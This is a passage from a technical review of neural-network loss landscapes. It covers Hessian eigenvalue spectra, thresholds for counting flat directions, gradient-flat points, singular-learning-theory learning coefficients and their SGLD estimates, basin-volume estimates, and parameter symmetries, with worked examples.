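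Outliers need far fewer steps. In *Hessian Surgery* (2026), where the largest eigenvalue is about 62,000 times larger than those in the bulk, ten steps recover all nine outliers. But below the limit of resolution, each Ritz value represents a large group of eigenvalues, and the method can't separate tiny ones from exact zeros. Smoothing the plot blurs them further. *Hessian Surgery* uses bell curves with a variance of 10⁻⁵ (a standard deviation of about 0.003), so a million exact zeros would be hard to distinguish from a million eigenvalues of 0.001.

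### Bulk and outliers in classifiers

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed exact Hessian spectra for small networks in 2016. They found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a handful of outliers that seemed to depend on the data. Many eigenvalues were near zero even at random starting weights. A year later, Sagun and colleagues separately varied the data, the network's width and the training method.

To vary the data, they drew points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 random clusters and trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 units to predict each point's cluster. In their main plot, the number of outliers equals the number of clusters. The two numbers match less closely in their appendix, which counts outliers under three cut-off rules. For a ReLU network with 20 clusters, cutting at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gives 4 outliers, while cutting at the largest ratio, or at a visible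 bend in the plot, gives 21. For a tanh network with five clusters, the gap rule gives 2 and the ratio rule gives 17.

They trained networks with 10 to 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The large eigenvalues hardly changed with width, so almost all the eigenvalues added by the extra weights were in the bulk. The outliers were larger, though, when each training step averaged the gradient over 512 images instead of 10.

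All these networks were small enough for their spectra to be calculated exactly. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature later made it possible to measure the spectra of larger image classifiers. Meterez and colleagues write that Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) and a series of papers by Papyan from 2018 onwards again reported a bulk and roughly as many outliers as classes.

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, explain the number of outliers by the way output gradients cluster. A classifier computes one score per class. They compared the gradients of these scores across many inputs and found that gradients of the same score point in similar directions whatever the input, while gradients of different scores are nearly perpendicular. With C classes, thousands of gradients therefore concentrate around C directions, and the Gauss–Newton matrix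 has large eigenvalues only there. (With perfect clustering there would be at most C − 1, since raising all scores equally changes nothing.)

Earlier work found that the Gauss–Newton matrix alone has a spectrum like the Hessian's outliers, while the residual term alone has one like the bulk. In random-matrix models of the sum of these two terms, the outliers merge into the bulk if the residual term grows large enough. The number of outliers therefore reflects the classes and the remaining errors, not the dimension of the solution set. That dimension depends on the bulk, part of which comes from symmetry directions.

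### Spectra of language models

Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of the spectrum near zero. They trained a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens on 3 billion tokens of web text. The model had 150 million weights, plus 18 million for converting tokens to and from vectors. They then ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on the Hessian and on the Gauss–Newton matrix, using 10 million tokens, and checked the procedure on artificial matrices with known spectra.

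In models trained on 1 or 64 text sequences per step, the spectrum has a group of larger eigenvalues, about as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary (8,192). Their eigenvectors lie mostly in the final layer, which computes a score for each token. Because the model chooses among tokens as an image network chooses among classes, this resembles the link between outliers and classes in image networks. Past this group, the eigenvalues decline smoothly as a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^−α. The exponent α is about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian, and it hardly depends on batch size. Granziol and Juarev also cite Tang and colleagues (2025), who found power laws in image networks and in language models with under a billion weights.

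Measurements of larger models are much coarser. Granziol and Juarev produced a spectrum for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, which they believe is the first for a language model of that size. They used ten Lanczos steps and did not correct the vectors for lost perpendicularity. By the rule of thumb, ten steps can't resolve eigenvalues below 1% of the largest, or about 4% if negative eigenvalues halve the effective number of steps. The plot therefore can't show how many of the 120 billion directions are flat.

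The plot shows very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev interpret them as evidence that the model had not memorised the test text, WikiText-2, since its loss on that text could still fall steeply. They call the plot "only indicative" because OpenAI has not published the training data. The negative eigenvalues also mean that the weights are not at a minimum of the loss on WikiText-2.

They also tested the common shortcut of computing each layer's curvature separately and ignoring the entries of the Hessian H that link different layers. For a random vector v, they compared the true product Hv with the product from this block-diagonal approximation. In a Qwen model with 600 million weights and 28 layers, the average error was 94% of the size of the true product. In a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion weights, it was 121%, which is worse than approximating the product as zero.

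The block-diagonal approximation is especially misleading for flat directions. If each weight of the two-weight network is a separate layer, the block-diagonal Hessian at (1, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, while the full Hessian has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The approximation misses the flat direction because following it requires changing both weights together. For any Gauss–Newton matrix, the approximation can lose flat directions in this way but can't add any.

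### Choosing a threshold for flatness

A power-law spectrum has no gap separating flat directions from steep ones. Meterez and colleagues found that the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues follow a power law from about the 100,000th to the 10-millionth, falling by a factor of about 80 over that range. Moving the cut-off between flat and steep from the start of that range to the end raises the share of directions counted as steep from 0.06% to 6%.

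Podorozhny sets the cut-off at 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue, for two reasons. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every eigenvalue by the same constant, so a fixed cut-off would give different counts for surfaces that differ only in scale. The estimates also can't resolve the bulk, so a band around zero keeps noise out of the counts.

But if the cut-off is relative to the largest eigenvalue, whether a direction counts as flat depends on how steep the steepest direction is. In plain gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue often rises during training to about the stability limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. Kalra and colleagues found that it also adjusts when the learning rate changes during training. A lower learning rate can therefore raise the cut-off and make more directions count as flat, even if their curvature has not changed.

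Alternatively, a researcher can set the threshold by how much the outputs may change. At an exact fit under the squared loss ½ Σ rⱼ², a step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the training outputs by s√λ to first order, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If the researcher tolerates a change of τ, the direction counts as flat when λ ≤ τ²/s². A step of length s along any combination of flat directions also stays within the tolerance.

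The table compares the two rules for a hypothetical network with a million weights, whose i-th Hessian eigenvalue is 100/i, a power law close to the Gauss–Newton one. The last column raises only the largest eigenvalue, from 100 to 1,000, as a tenfold lower learning rate might.

| Rule for a flat direction | Cut-off | Flat directions | Flat directions if the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
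| At most 10⁻³ of the largest eigenvalue | 0.1 | about 999,000 | about 999,900 |
| At most 10⁻⁵ of the largest eigenvalue | 0.001 | about 900,000 | about 990,000 |
| Outputs change by at most 0.1 over a step of length 1 | 0.01 | about 990,000 | about 990,000 |
| Outputs change by at most 0.1 over a step of length 5 | 0.0004 | about 750,000 | about 750,000 |

Under the strictest cut-off that Huang and colleagues used, a direction is flat if its eigenvalue is below 10⁻⁷ of the largest. This network has no flat directions by that standard, because its smallest eigenvalue is 10⁻⁴. Its null space is also empty under the exact definition, because none of its eigenvalues is zero. But under the most lenient cut-off in their range, 99.9% of its directions count as flat.

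The output rule suits questions about solution sets better because it specifies what stays the same and over what distance. It is still somewhat arbitrary, because a step of a given length can have different effects at points that give the same network. For example, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) on the hyperbola give the same network but have steep eigenvalues of 2 and about 100. The rule also depends on the second-order formula, which becomes less reliable as the step grows.

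### Networks that are not at a minimum

The Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative eigenvalues of the Hessian must come from the residual term. Sagun and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues after long training were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers, and took this as a sign that the residual term is small.

That is reasonable for the outliers but less so for the bulk, where a small term can change which directions count as flat. In the language models Meterez and colleagues trained, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix agree, but the Hessian's smaller eigenvalues decline more slowly, so the residual term seems to matter most in the directions with the least curvature. They also rescaled the Hessian as Adam, their optimiser, rescales each weight's updates. After rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large in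 magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. The eigenvectors of these negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in one type of layer, and the researchers suspect that units that rarely activate are responsible.

The loss can also stop falling before training reaches a minimum. Podorozhny trained a network called FINER to reproduce an image. Late in training with Adam, 19% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative, with magnitudes above 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue. After a million steps, the reconstruction had reached 78 decibels, a logarithmic measure of accuracy. A method that uses negative curvature reached 133 decibels, a squared error more than 300,000 times smaller. Podorozhny developed this method and gave it about four times as much computing time, but the result shows that Adam's plateau was far above the lowest loss.

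Flat directions can also occur on a slope. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call a point gradient-flat if its gradient lies in the Hessian's null space, so that Hg = 0. Every point with zero gradient meets this condition, but so do some points with a large gradient. Their example is the function

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

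At (√2, 0), the Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and 0, and the slope along the direction with eigenvalue 0 is about 3.3. The function's value there is about 47.7, and it falls to 6.25 at the only minimum, (−3, 0). The bottom of a flat valley could have the same eigenvalues, so someone who looked only at them could mistake this point for part of a curve of solutions.

Such points also trap algorithms that search for points where the gradient is zero. One such algorithm minimises ½|g|². The gradient of this function is Hg, which is zero at any gradient-flat point, so the search stops there. Frye and colleagues ran a related algorithm 100 times on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), using small images of digits. Only 14% of runs ended with a gradient small enough to suggest a true critical point, while 28% ended in gradient-flat regions. At some stage, 89% of runs passed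 through a point where nearly all of the gradient was in the approximate null space of H.

They used the same evidence to question earlier surveys of critical points. One survey had accepted any point with a squared gradient norm below 10⁻⁶, but many of their own runs were still far from a critical point at that level. Their networks were tiny, and ordinary training doesn't search for zero gradient in this way, so the percentages don't show how often trained networks end up in such regions.

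A curvature threshold therefore needs a matching check on the gradient. Over a step of length 1, a slope of 0.001 along a flat direction changes the loss by as much as an eigenvalue of 0.002 would. Frye and colleagues suggest computing gᵀHg/|g|², the curvature along the gradient, which takes one Hessian–vector product. If this value is near zero but the gradient isn't tiny, the point may lie on a slope. Podorozhny starts the Lanczos method from the gradient instead of a random vector, so the Lanczos weights show how much of the gradient lies in flat directions.

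### Measuring on part of the data

Researchers usually compute the Hessian on a sample of the training data, and a small sample can create flat directions. At the five-weight solution, the Hessian computed on both examples has three flat directions. Without the example whose input is 1, only the gradient (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) remains, and the Hessian has four flat directions. Raising a₁ and b₁ equally is then flat, although the curvature in that direction is 2 when both examples are included.

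The sample size also limits the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix at larger scales. Under cross-entropy, each image in a ten-class problem adds at most nine to the rank. *Hessian Surgery* uses 128 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so its matrix has rank at most 1,152, regardless of the full data set. This limit matters little for finding nine outliers, but a count of flat directions would mostly reflect the sample size.

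This problem affects language models less because each token gives thousands of scores. *WinQ* (2026), which studies the training of compressed language models, estimates spectra from 200,000 tokens. Meterez and colleagues compared Gauss–Newton spectra from 10 million and 100 million tokens and found no significant difference, even among the small eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev increased the sample for Pythia-160M from 1% to 30% of their data, with little effect on the spectrum.

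Both comparisons concern eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors can still change. *Hessian Surgery* compares the space spanned by the top nine eigenvectors in smaller samples with the same space in a sample of 512 examples. The average angle between the two spaces is 24.2° with 128 examples and 14.3° with 256.

Individual flat directions are even less stable. If a matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.001 and 0, and new data add 0.001 to the entries linking neighbouring eigenvectors, the steep eigenvector turns by about 0.06°, while the other two turn by about 32° within the plane they span. The plane hardly moves, because a wide gap separates its eigenvalues from the steep one. A power-law spectrum has no such gap, so directions just above and just below the cut-off can mix as well.

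A measured spectrum therefore supports a claim about one set of weights, one data set and one threshold, such as how many directions have curvature above 0.01 at the end of training, measured on 10 million tokens. Sometimes the claim holds more widely. For example, Meterez and colleagues measured spectra at the midpoint and the end of training and found little change between them.

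## Flatness beyond second order, and volume

Even an exact Hessian spectrum can mislead us about the solution set, because the Hessian leaves out the higher-order terms that determine whether the loss rises along a flat direction. Some researchers therefore measure the volume of weight space where the loss is below ε, and how fast that volume shrinks as ε decreases.

### Three minima with zero eigenvalues

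A minimum is degenerate if its Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue. Three loss functions of two weights, a and b, show how different such minima can be.

The loss a⁴ + b⁴ is zero only at the origin, so its solution set is a single point. All the second derivatives are also zero there, so the Hessian has two zero eigenvalues even though there is no surface of solutions.

The loss ½a², taken as a function of two parameters a and b, is zero along the whole line a = 0. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0, and the flat direction runs along the line, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the dimension of the solution set.

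With a target of 0 instead of 1, the two-weight network has the loss ½(ab)², and its solutions are the two axes. At (0, 1) the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the number of zero eigenvalues again matches the dimension of the solution set. At the origin, where the axes cross, both eigenvalues are zero, although each axis has only one dimension. Moving from the origin along either axis keeps the loss at zero, but changing both weights raises it, and a step to (0.1, 0.1) gives a loss of 0.00005.

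### How volume shrinks with the tolerance

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings, within some bounded region, whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. (From here on, λ means the learning coefficient, and h stands for a Hessian eigenvalue.) The formula comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different weights can give the same function. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A smaller λ therefore means that more low-loss volume remains as the tolerance tightens.

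On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.00005, the loss ½a² is below ε when |a| < 0.01, which covers 1% of the square. The loss ½(ab)² is below ε when |ab| < 0.01. In the quarter where both weights are positive, which has area 1, every a qualifies when b is below 0.01, and for larger b, a must be below 0.01/b. Integrating over b gives 0.01 + 0.01 × ln 100, or about 5.6%. The other quarters are mirror images, so the share is the same for the full square.

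The table adds an ordinary bowl, ½(a² + b²), for comparison.

| Loss | Zero eigenvalues at the origin | Solutions | λ | m | Share at ε = 0.00005 | Share at ε = 0.0000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(a² + b²) | 0 | one point | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| a⁴ + b⁴ | 2 | one point | ½ | 1 | 0.66% | 0.066% |
| ½a² | 1 | a line | ½ | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| ½(ab)² | 2 | two crossing lines | ½ | 2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |

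All three degenerate minima have λ = ½, although their solution sets are a point, a line and a pair of crossing lines. The learning coefficient λ therefore can't show whether a solution is isolated. It also can't be determined from the Hessian alone. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that λ equals half the Hessian's rank only when the loss is locally a sum of squares. In general, half the rank is only a lower bound on λ, and this bound is zero for a⁴ + b⁴ and ½(ab)².

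To calculate λ exactly, mathematicians change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of powers. For a⁴ + b⁴, substituting a = u and b = uv gives u⁴(1 + v⁴) and multiplies areas by |u|. If the loss behaves like u^(2k) and the area factor like |u|^p, that coordinate contributes (p + 1)/(2k), which here is 2/4 = ½. The learning coefficient is the smallest such value, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it at the same point. The loss ½(ab)² is already a product of powers, and both weights contribute ½, so m = 2.

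Crossings can matter even though Cooper's theorem excludes them for almost all targets. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) instead assume that the network can represent the true function exactly, and under that assumption the solution sets of neural networks do have such singular points. A near-crossing also has much the same effect on volume as a crossing. With a target of 0.001 the crossing disappears, but at ε = 0.00005 the low-loss set still covers about 5.6% of the square.

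### Why the determinant formula fails

The usual way to estimate a volume from curvature is to treat the loss near the minimum as quadratic. If all the eigenvalues h₁, …, hₙ of the Hessian H are positive, the displacements δ from the minimum with ½δᵀHδ ≤ ε fill an ellipsoid whose i-th semi-axis has length √(2ε/hᵢ). Its volume is proportional to the product of the semi-axes, and therefore to ε^(n/2)/√(det H), because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. The factor 1/√(det H) also appears when statisticians approximate a distribution over weights by a Gaussian.

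One zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the volume infinite. A tiny positive eigenvalue keeps the volume finite but can still make it far too large. With eigenvalues 1 and 10⁻¹⁰ and ε = 0.00005, the ellipse has semi-axes of 0.01 and 1,000 and an area of about 31. The whole square has an area of 4, and the low-loss strip inside it has an area of 0.04.

The positive eigenvalues alone are sometimes enough to show how the volume scales. Murfet and colleagues consider a loss that is a sum of squares c₁w₁² + … + cₖwₖ² in k directions and doesn't depend on the others. The volume is then proportional to ε^(k/2)/√(c₁⋯cₖ), so λ = k/2. This applies to ½a² and the smooth solution surfaces in Cooper's theorem, but not to a⁴ + b⁴ or the crossing, where there are no positive eigenvalues.

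Even where the repair works, the volume depends more on the number of steep directions than on how steep they are. At ε = 10⁻⁶, having two fewer steep directions increases the volume about as much as dividing the product of the curvatures by 10¹².

Another advantage of the exponent over the volume is that it doesn't depend on the units of the weights. Halving the units of both weights multiplies every area by four but leaves λ unchanged. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Such a change stretches volumes near the minimum by a bounded factor, which affects the constant c but not the exponent.

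### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a typical neural network. Lau and colleagues estimate a local version, the local learning coefficient, which describes the volume near one trained network. They let the weights wander randomly around the trained weights w* and record how much the loss rises. The wandering weights w should follow a probability density proportional to

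exp(−NβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

where N is the number of training examples, β = 1/log N, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w*. The estimate is Nβ times the difference between the average loss of the samples and the loss at w*.

For the loss ½a² without the pull, a follows a Gaussian with variance 1/(Nβ). The average loss is then 1/(2Nβ), and multiplying it by Nβ gives the correct estimate, ½. More generally, if the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/(Nβ).

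The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step.

The pull towards w* reintroduces a threshold for flatness. For a quadratic loss with eigenvalues hᵢ, perfect sampling gives an estimate of ½ Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + γ/(Nβ)). This is half of MacKay's effective dimension, with γ/(Nβ) in place of ε. Lau and colleagues used γ = 100 for a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, so the threshold was about 0.018.

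Also, the theory's λ describes the expected loss on data from the true source, whereas the solution set here is defined by the training loss. A network with more weights than examples can fit the training data in many ways that fail on new data, so the training loss may have many more flat directions than the expected loss.

### Tests of the estimator

Deep linear networks provide the best check, because Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated random networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights, the largest with up to 40 hidden layers, and reported 545 runs. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across this range, whether sampling started from the weights that generated the data or from weights found by training.

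The check has two weaknesses. First, the formula gives the smallest coefficient among all exact solutions, while the estimate is for one solution. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were. Second, the researchers chose different sampler settings for different network sizes, and some runs diverged.

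Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a benchmark that generates solutions with different known coefficients inside the same linear network. They compared five samplers on models with up to about 100 million weights. The best was a version of SGLD that adapts each weight's step size to the size of its recent gradients.

For non-linear networks, the evidence is indirect. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full data set. The two samplers agreed almost exactly for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that using small batches adds little error, but both samplers could be wrong in the same way.

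Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. The true coefficients are unknown, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing runs.

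In a small transformer with 3.3 million weights, the estimate of λ was a tiny fraction of the weight count and varied little across ten training runs. For the digit classifier with 1.9 million weights, the estimate was about 1,000. A quadratic bowl in n dimensions has λ = n/2, so this corresponds to about 2,000 effective weights, or 0.1% of the total, at the threshold the sampler used.

Furman and Lau also rescaled adjacent layers of small ReLU networks, which changes the curvature but not the function. They varied the scaling factor over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same up to sampling error. To make this feasible, they set each layer's step size by hand from the known scaling factor. On the hyperbola ab = 1, for example, a sampler with one step size for all weights would need steps about 50 times smaller at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). The experiment shows that a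 well-adapted sampler gives invariant estimates, but in practice nobody knows in advance how to adapt it.

### Settings, tolerance and the large-data limit

Estimates depend on the sampler's settings. According to Lau and colleagues, steps that are too small keep the sampler from reaching equilibrium and make the estimate too low, while steps that are too large make it too high or send the weights to infinity. The estimate can even be negative if the sampler reaches a region of lower loss than its starting point. A stronger pull toward the starting point reduces this problem, but it can outweigh the loss's effect on the samples.

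In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings fixed on one type of network transferred badly to another, where they gave an estimate of 157 ± 57. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, and no choice of settings could calibrate it.

No theorem guarantees that SGLD converges on losses like these. Existing proofs assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly, and Hitchcock and Hoogland identify this as the difficulty. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for the two-weight network the gradient grows with the cube of the distance from the origin along the diagonal. A sampler that gets far enough out therefore overshoots to a point even farther away. The pull and small steps make this less likely. SGLD gives good local estimates in experiments, for reasons that aren't fully understood.

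Exact learning coefficients for more models would help in checking the accuracy of estimates. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) provides them for models with two weights, and notes how much work it takes to calibrate a sampler without them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) goes beyond the linear case, deriving formulas for shallow networks whose units square their inputs. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) gives exact values for another class of models and recommends trying the SGLD estimator on them. Furman and Lau thought in 2024 that checking accuracy for deep non-linear networks would require substantial new mathematics.

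The answer also depends on the loss tolerance ε. Bushnaq and colleagues define λ(ε) as the slope of log V against log ε at a chosen ε, instead of taking the limit as ε → 0. Their example is a single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Both terms equal c⁴ at w = c. (The paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4).) At losses well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates and λ(ε) is ¼, while at losses well below c⁴ it is ½. If c = 0.01, the change comes at a loss of about 10⁻⁸, which few training runs reach. The theoretical coefficient is ½, but ¼ describes the losses that matter in practice. They describe the choice of ε as an open problem. One suggestion is to use the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

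They also object to the standard coefficient because networks that compute different functions can have the same loss, and because real networks often aren't at a minimum. They propose instead measuring the difference from the trained network's own outputs, much as Huang and colleagues do. The resulting coefficient is at least as high as the standard one, because matching every output is a stricter condition than matching the loss.

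Singular learning theory predicts what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, and its predictions may be inaccurate until the amount of data is very large. At the crossing, the theory implies that low-loss volume concentrates around the origin in that limit. But only 18% of the volume lies within the central square where both weights are below 0.1 in size when ε = 0.00005, and only 69% does when ε = 5 × 10⁻¹³.

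In the online discussion *My impression of singular learning theory*, one participant used the same crossing to explain that the theory adds a preference for the origin over other points on the axes. Every exact solution there computes the zero function, and the original poster asked why it should matter which one training finds. The poster also doubted that the large-data limit led to new predictions about real networks, and objected to the assumption that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The values of such a function in any small region determine it everywhere.

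*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that Langevin sampling is drawn from lower-dimensional parts of the solution set towards more singular, higher-dimensional parts, and that the pull grows very strong close to them. The result requires an analytic loss, so ReLU networks would need a separate theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they fit the data, but that the theory does not directly apply to stochastic gradient descent.

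### Measuring a basin's volume

The learning coefficient describes how volume changes, not how large it is. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the size directly, as the probability that random initial weights would land in the region around a trained network where the outputs stay almost the same. They count outputs as almost the same if their KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, is below 0.01 nats.

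They pick a random direction from the trained weights and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cut-off. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. The region includes only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without crossing the cut-off, so it can miss parts of a curved valley.

Some directions have no effect on the outputs. In Scherlis and Belrose's digit data, for example, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can grow without limit and the region's ordinary volume is infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the region's probability under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights. This probability depends on how far the trained network lies from typical initial weights as well as on the size of the region.

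For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). The denominator has 360 million zeros, or about 12 per weight. They measured the divergence on 20 text sequences.

The true probability could be far higher, because a long, thin region has most of its volume in a few directions that random sampling almost never hits. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid with half its semi-axes of length 1 and half of length 10. A typical random direction gives r ≈ 1.41, but a ball of the same volume has radius 3.16. Using the typical r would therefore understate the volume by about 350 orders of magnitude. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ, so Scherlis and Belrose treat their figures as lower bounds.

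They improved the bound by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the bias. To find the weights along which the loss was likely to be flat, they used running averages of squared gradients, which the Adam optimiser already stores. The resulting estimates were larger and therefore better. Surprisingly, using the full Hessian in a network of 4,810 weights was hardly better than using no curvature information. They suspected that the flattest directions near the minimum don't quite line up with the longest directions of the region. How far the improved estimates are from the true value remains unknown.

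Comparisons between networks may be more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, and another with a penalty that made it fit the training data but perform badly on held-out images. The network that generalised badly had the larger estimated volume for much of training but ended with the smaller one. They regard this as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, the idea that training tends to find networks that generalise well because such networks occupy more of weight space.

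When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cut-off ε, the volume changed roughly as ε^(n/2), as it would if no direction were flat. Estimates of the learning coefficient are far below n/2. They suggest that the difference comes from using KL divergence or from the Gaussian weighting. The sampling method may also contribute. A random direction almost never lies exactly in the null space, so for a quadratic loss the distance r to the cut-off shrinks as √ε, and rⁿ as ε^(n/2), however many eigenvalues are zero. For the two-parameter loss ½a², sampled directions would suggest that the area within the cut-off is proportional to ε, but its true share of the square is proportional to √ε. The observed scaling is therefore weak evidence against a large null space.

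### Tiny volumes and sparse solutions

A probability of 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) implies that nobody will find this network by drawing random weights, but not that the network is isolated. If each of 31 million weights could take any value in 90% of its allowed range, independently of the others, the solutions would form a single solid block with room to move in every direction. Yet they would fill only about 1 part in 10^(1.4 million) of weight space, mostly because so many fractions are multiplied together.

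The estimate also covers only one neighbourhood of the solution set. Reordering 512 hidden units alone produces about 10^1166 copies of a network, each with a neighbourhood of the same size. Including all these copies would barely change an exponent of 360 million, but the number of solutions that are not copies is unknown.

Conversely, an isolated solution can have a lot of low-loss volume around it. Lau and colleagues describe a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 and output w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ and f₂ are fixed functions. The only exact solution is w = 0 (λ = 1/16) if the target is f₂, and w = 1 (λ = ½) if the target is f₁. If the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1, the weights with mean squared error below 10⁻⁴ fill 56% of the range for f₂ and 0.13% for f₁, a more than 400-fold difference.

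## Whether flat directions lead to different networks

The networks in a low-loss region can all compute the same function, as those on the curve ab = 1 do, even if the region has many dimensions and a large volume. Moving along a flat direction can therefore change the weights without changing what the network computes or how it computes it.

### Symmetries and zero eigenvalues

Rescaling the two weights along this curve changes the curvature but not the function the network computes. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, credit Dinh and colleagues (2017) with showing that such rescaling can make a flat minimum sharp without affecting how well the network generalises. This is a problem for any argument that infers the network's behaviour from the size of the eigenvalues.

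Rescaling doesn't change the number of exactly zero eigenvalues at a minimum. If the rescaling multiplies the weights by a diagonal matrix D, the Hessian at the new point is D⁻¹HD⁻¹, which has the same rank as H. But rescaling can change a count that uses a threshold. Suppose a network consists of two separate copies of the two-weight network, each with target 1. When all four weights are 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Rescaling the first copy to (100, 0.01) raises its steep eigenvalue to about 10,000. If a direction counts as flat when its eigenvalue is below 10⁻³ of the largest, the cut-off rises from 0.002 to 10. The second copy's eigenvalue of 2 is now below the cut-off, so the number of flat directions rises from two to three, although the network computes the same function.

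Swapping two hidden units, together with all their weights, is also a symmetry. In the five-weight network, it takes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The swap is a discrete jump, so it doesn't produce a zero eigenvalue. A path of exact fits does join the two points, because setting a₁ = b₁ = cos t and a₂ = b₂ = sin t keeps a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ equal to 1. But this path comes from a different symmetry, rotation, which the network has because its hidden units are linear. With tanh units, the rotation would change the outputs, but the swap still would not.

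A continuous symmetry always gives a zero eigenvalue at a minimum. Suppose that a family of weight changes φ(α, θ), with φ(0, θ) = θ, never changes the loss. Let u(θ) be the direction in which the weights start to move as α increases from zero. For the rescaling (e^α a, e^−α b), this direction is (a, −b). The loss is constant along the movement, so ∇Lᵀu = 0 at every θ. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

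Hu + Uᵀ∇L = 0,

where U is the matrix of first derivatives of u. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so Hu = 0. Elsewhere the symmetry direction can have curvature. At (1.1, 1), Hu is (−0.1, 0.11), which the other term, (0.1, −0.11), cancels. The Gauss–Newton matrix behaves more simply. If the symmetry preserves the outputs themselves and not just the loss, then Ju = 0, and the Gauss–Newton matrix has a zero eigenvalue at every weight setting.

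### Approximate symmetries in ReLU networks

Exact symmetries account for few of the near-zero Hessian eigenvalues of a ReLU network, since they guarantee only about one zero eigenvalue per hidden unit. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, propose that most of the others come from exact symmetries of linear networks that hold approximately in ReLU networks.

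Kühn and Rosenow start with a linear network whose output is W₂W₁x, with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ by MW₁ and W₂ by W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. M has N² independent entries, so the Hessian at an exact fit has N² zero eigenvalues. The other NC eigenvalues are generally non-zero. With N = 20 and C = 3, the network has 460 weights, and its Hessian has 400 zero eigenvalues and 60 non-zero ones. The rank formula of Singh and colleagues gives the same count. Kühn and Rosenow also give an explicit set of eigenvectors, which lets them check whether the same directions stay flat in a non-linear network.

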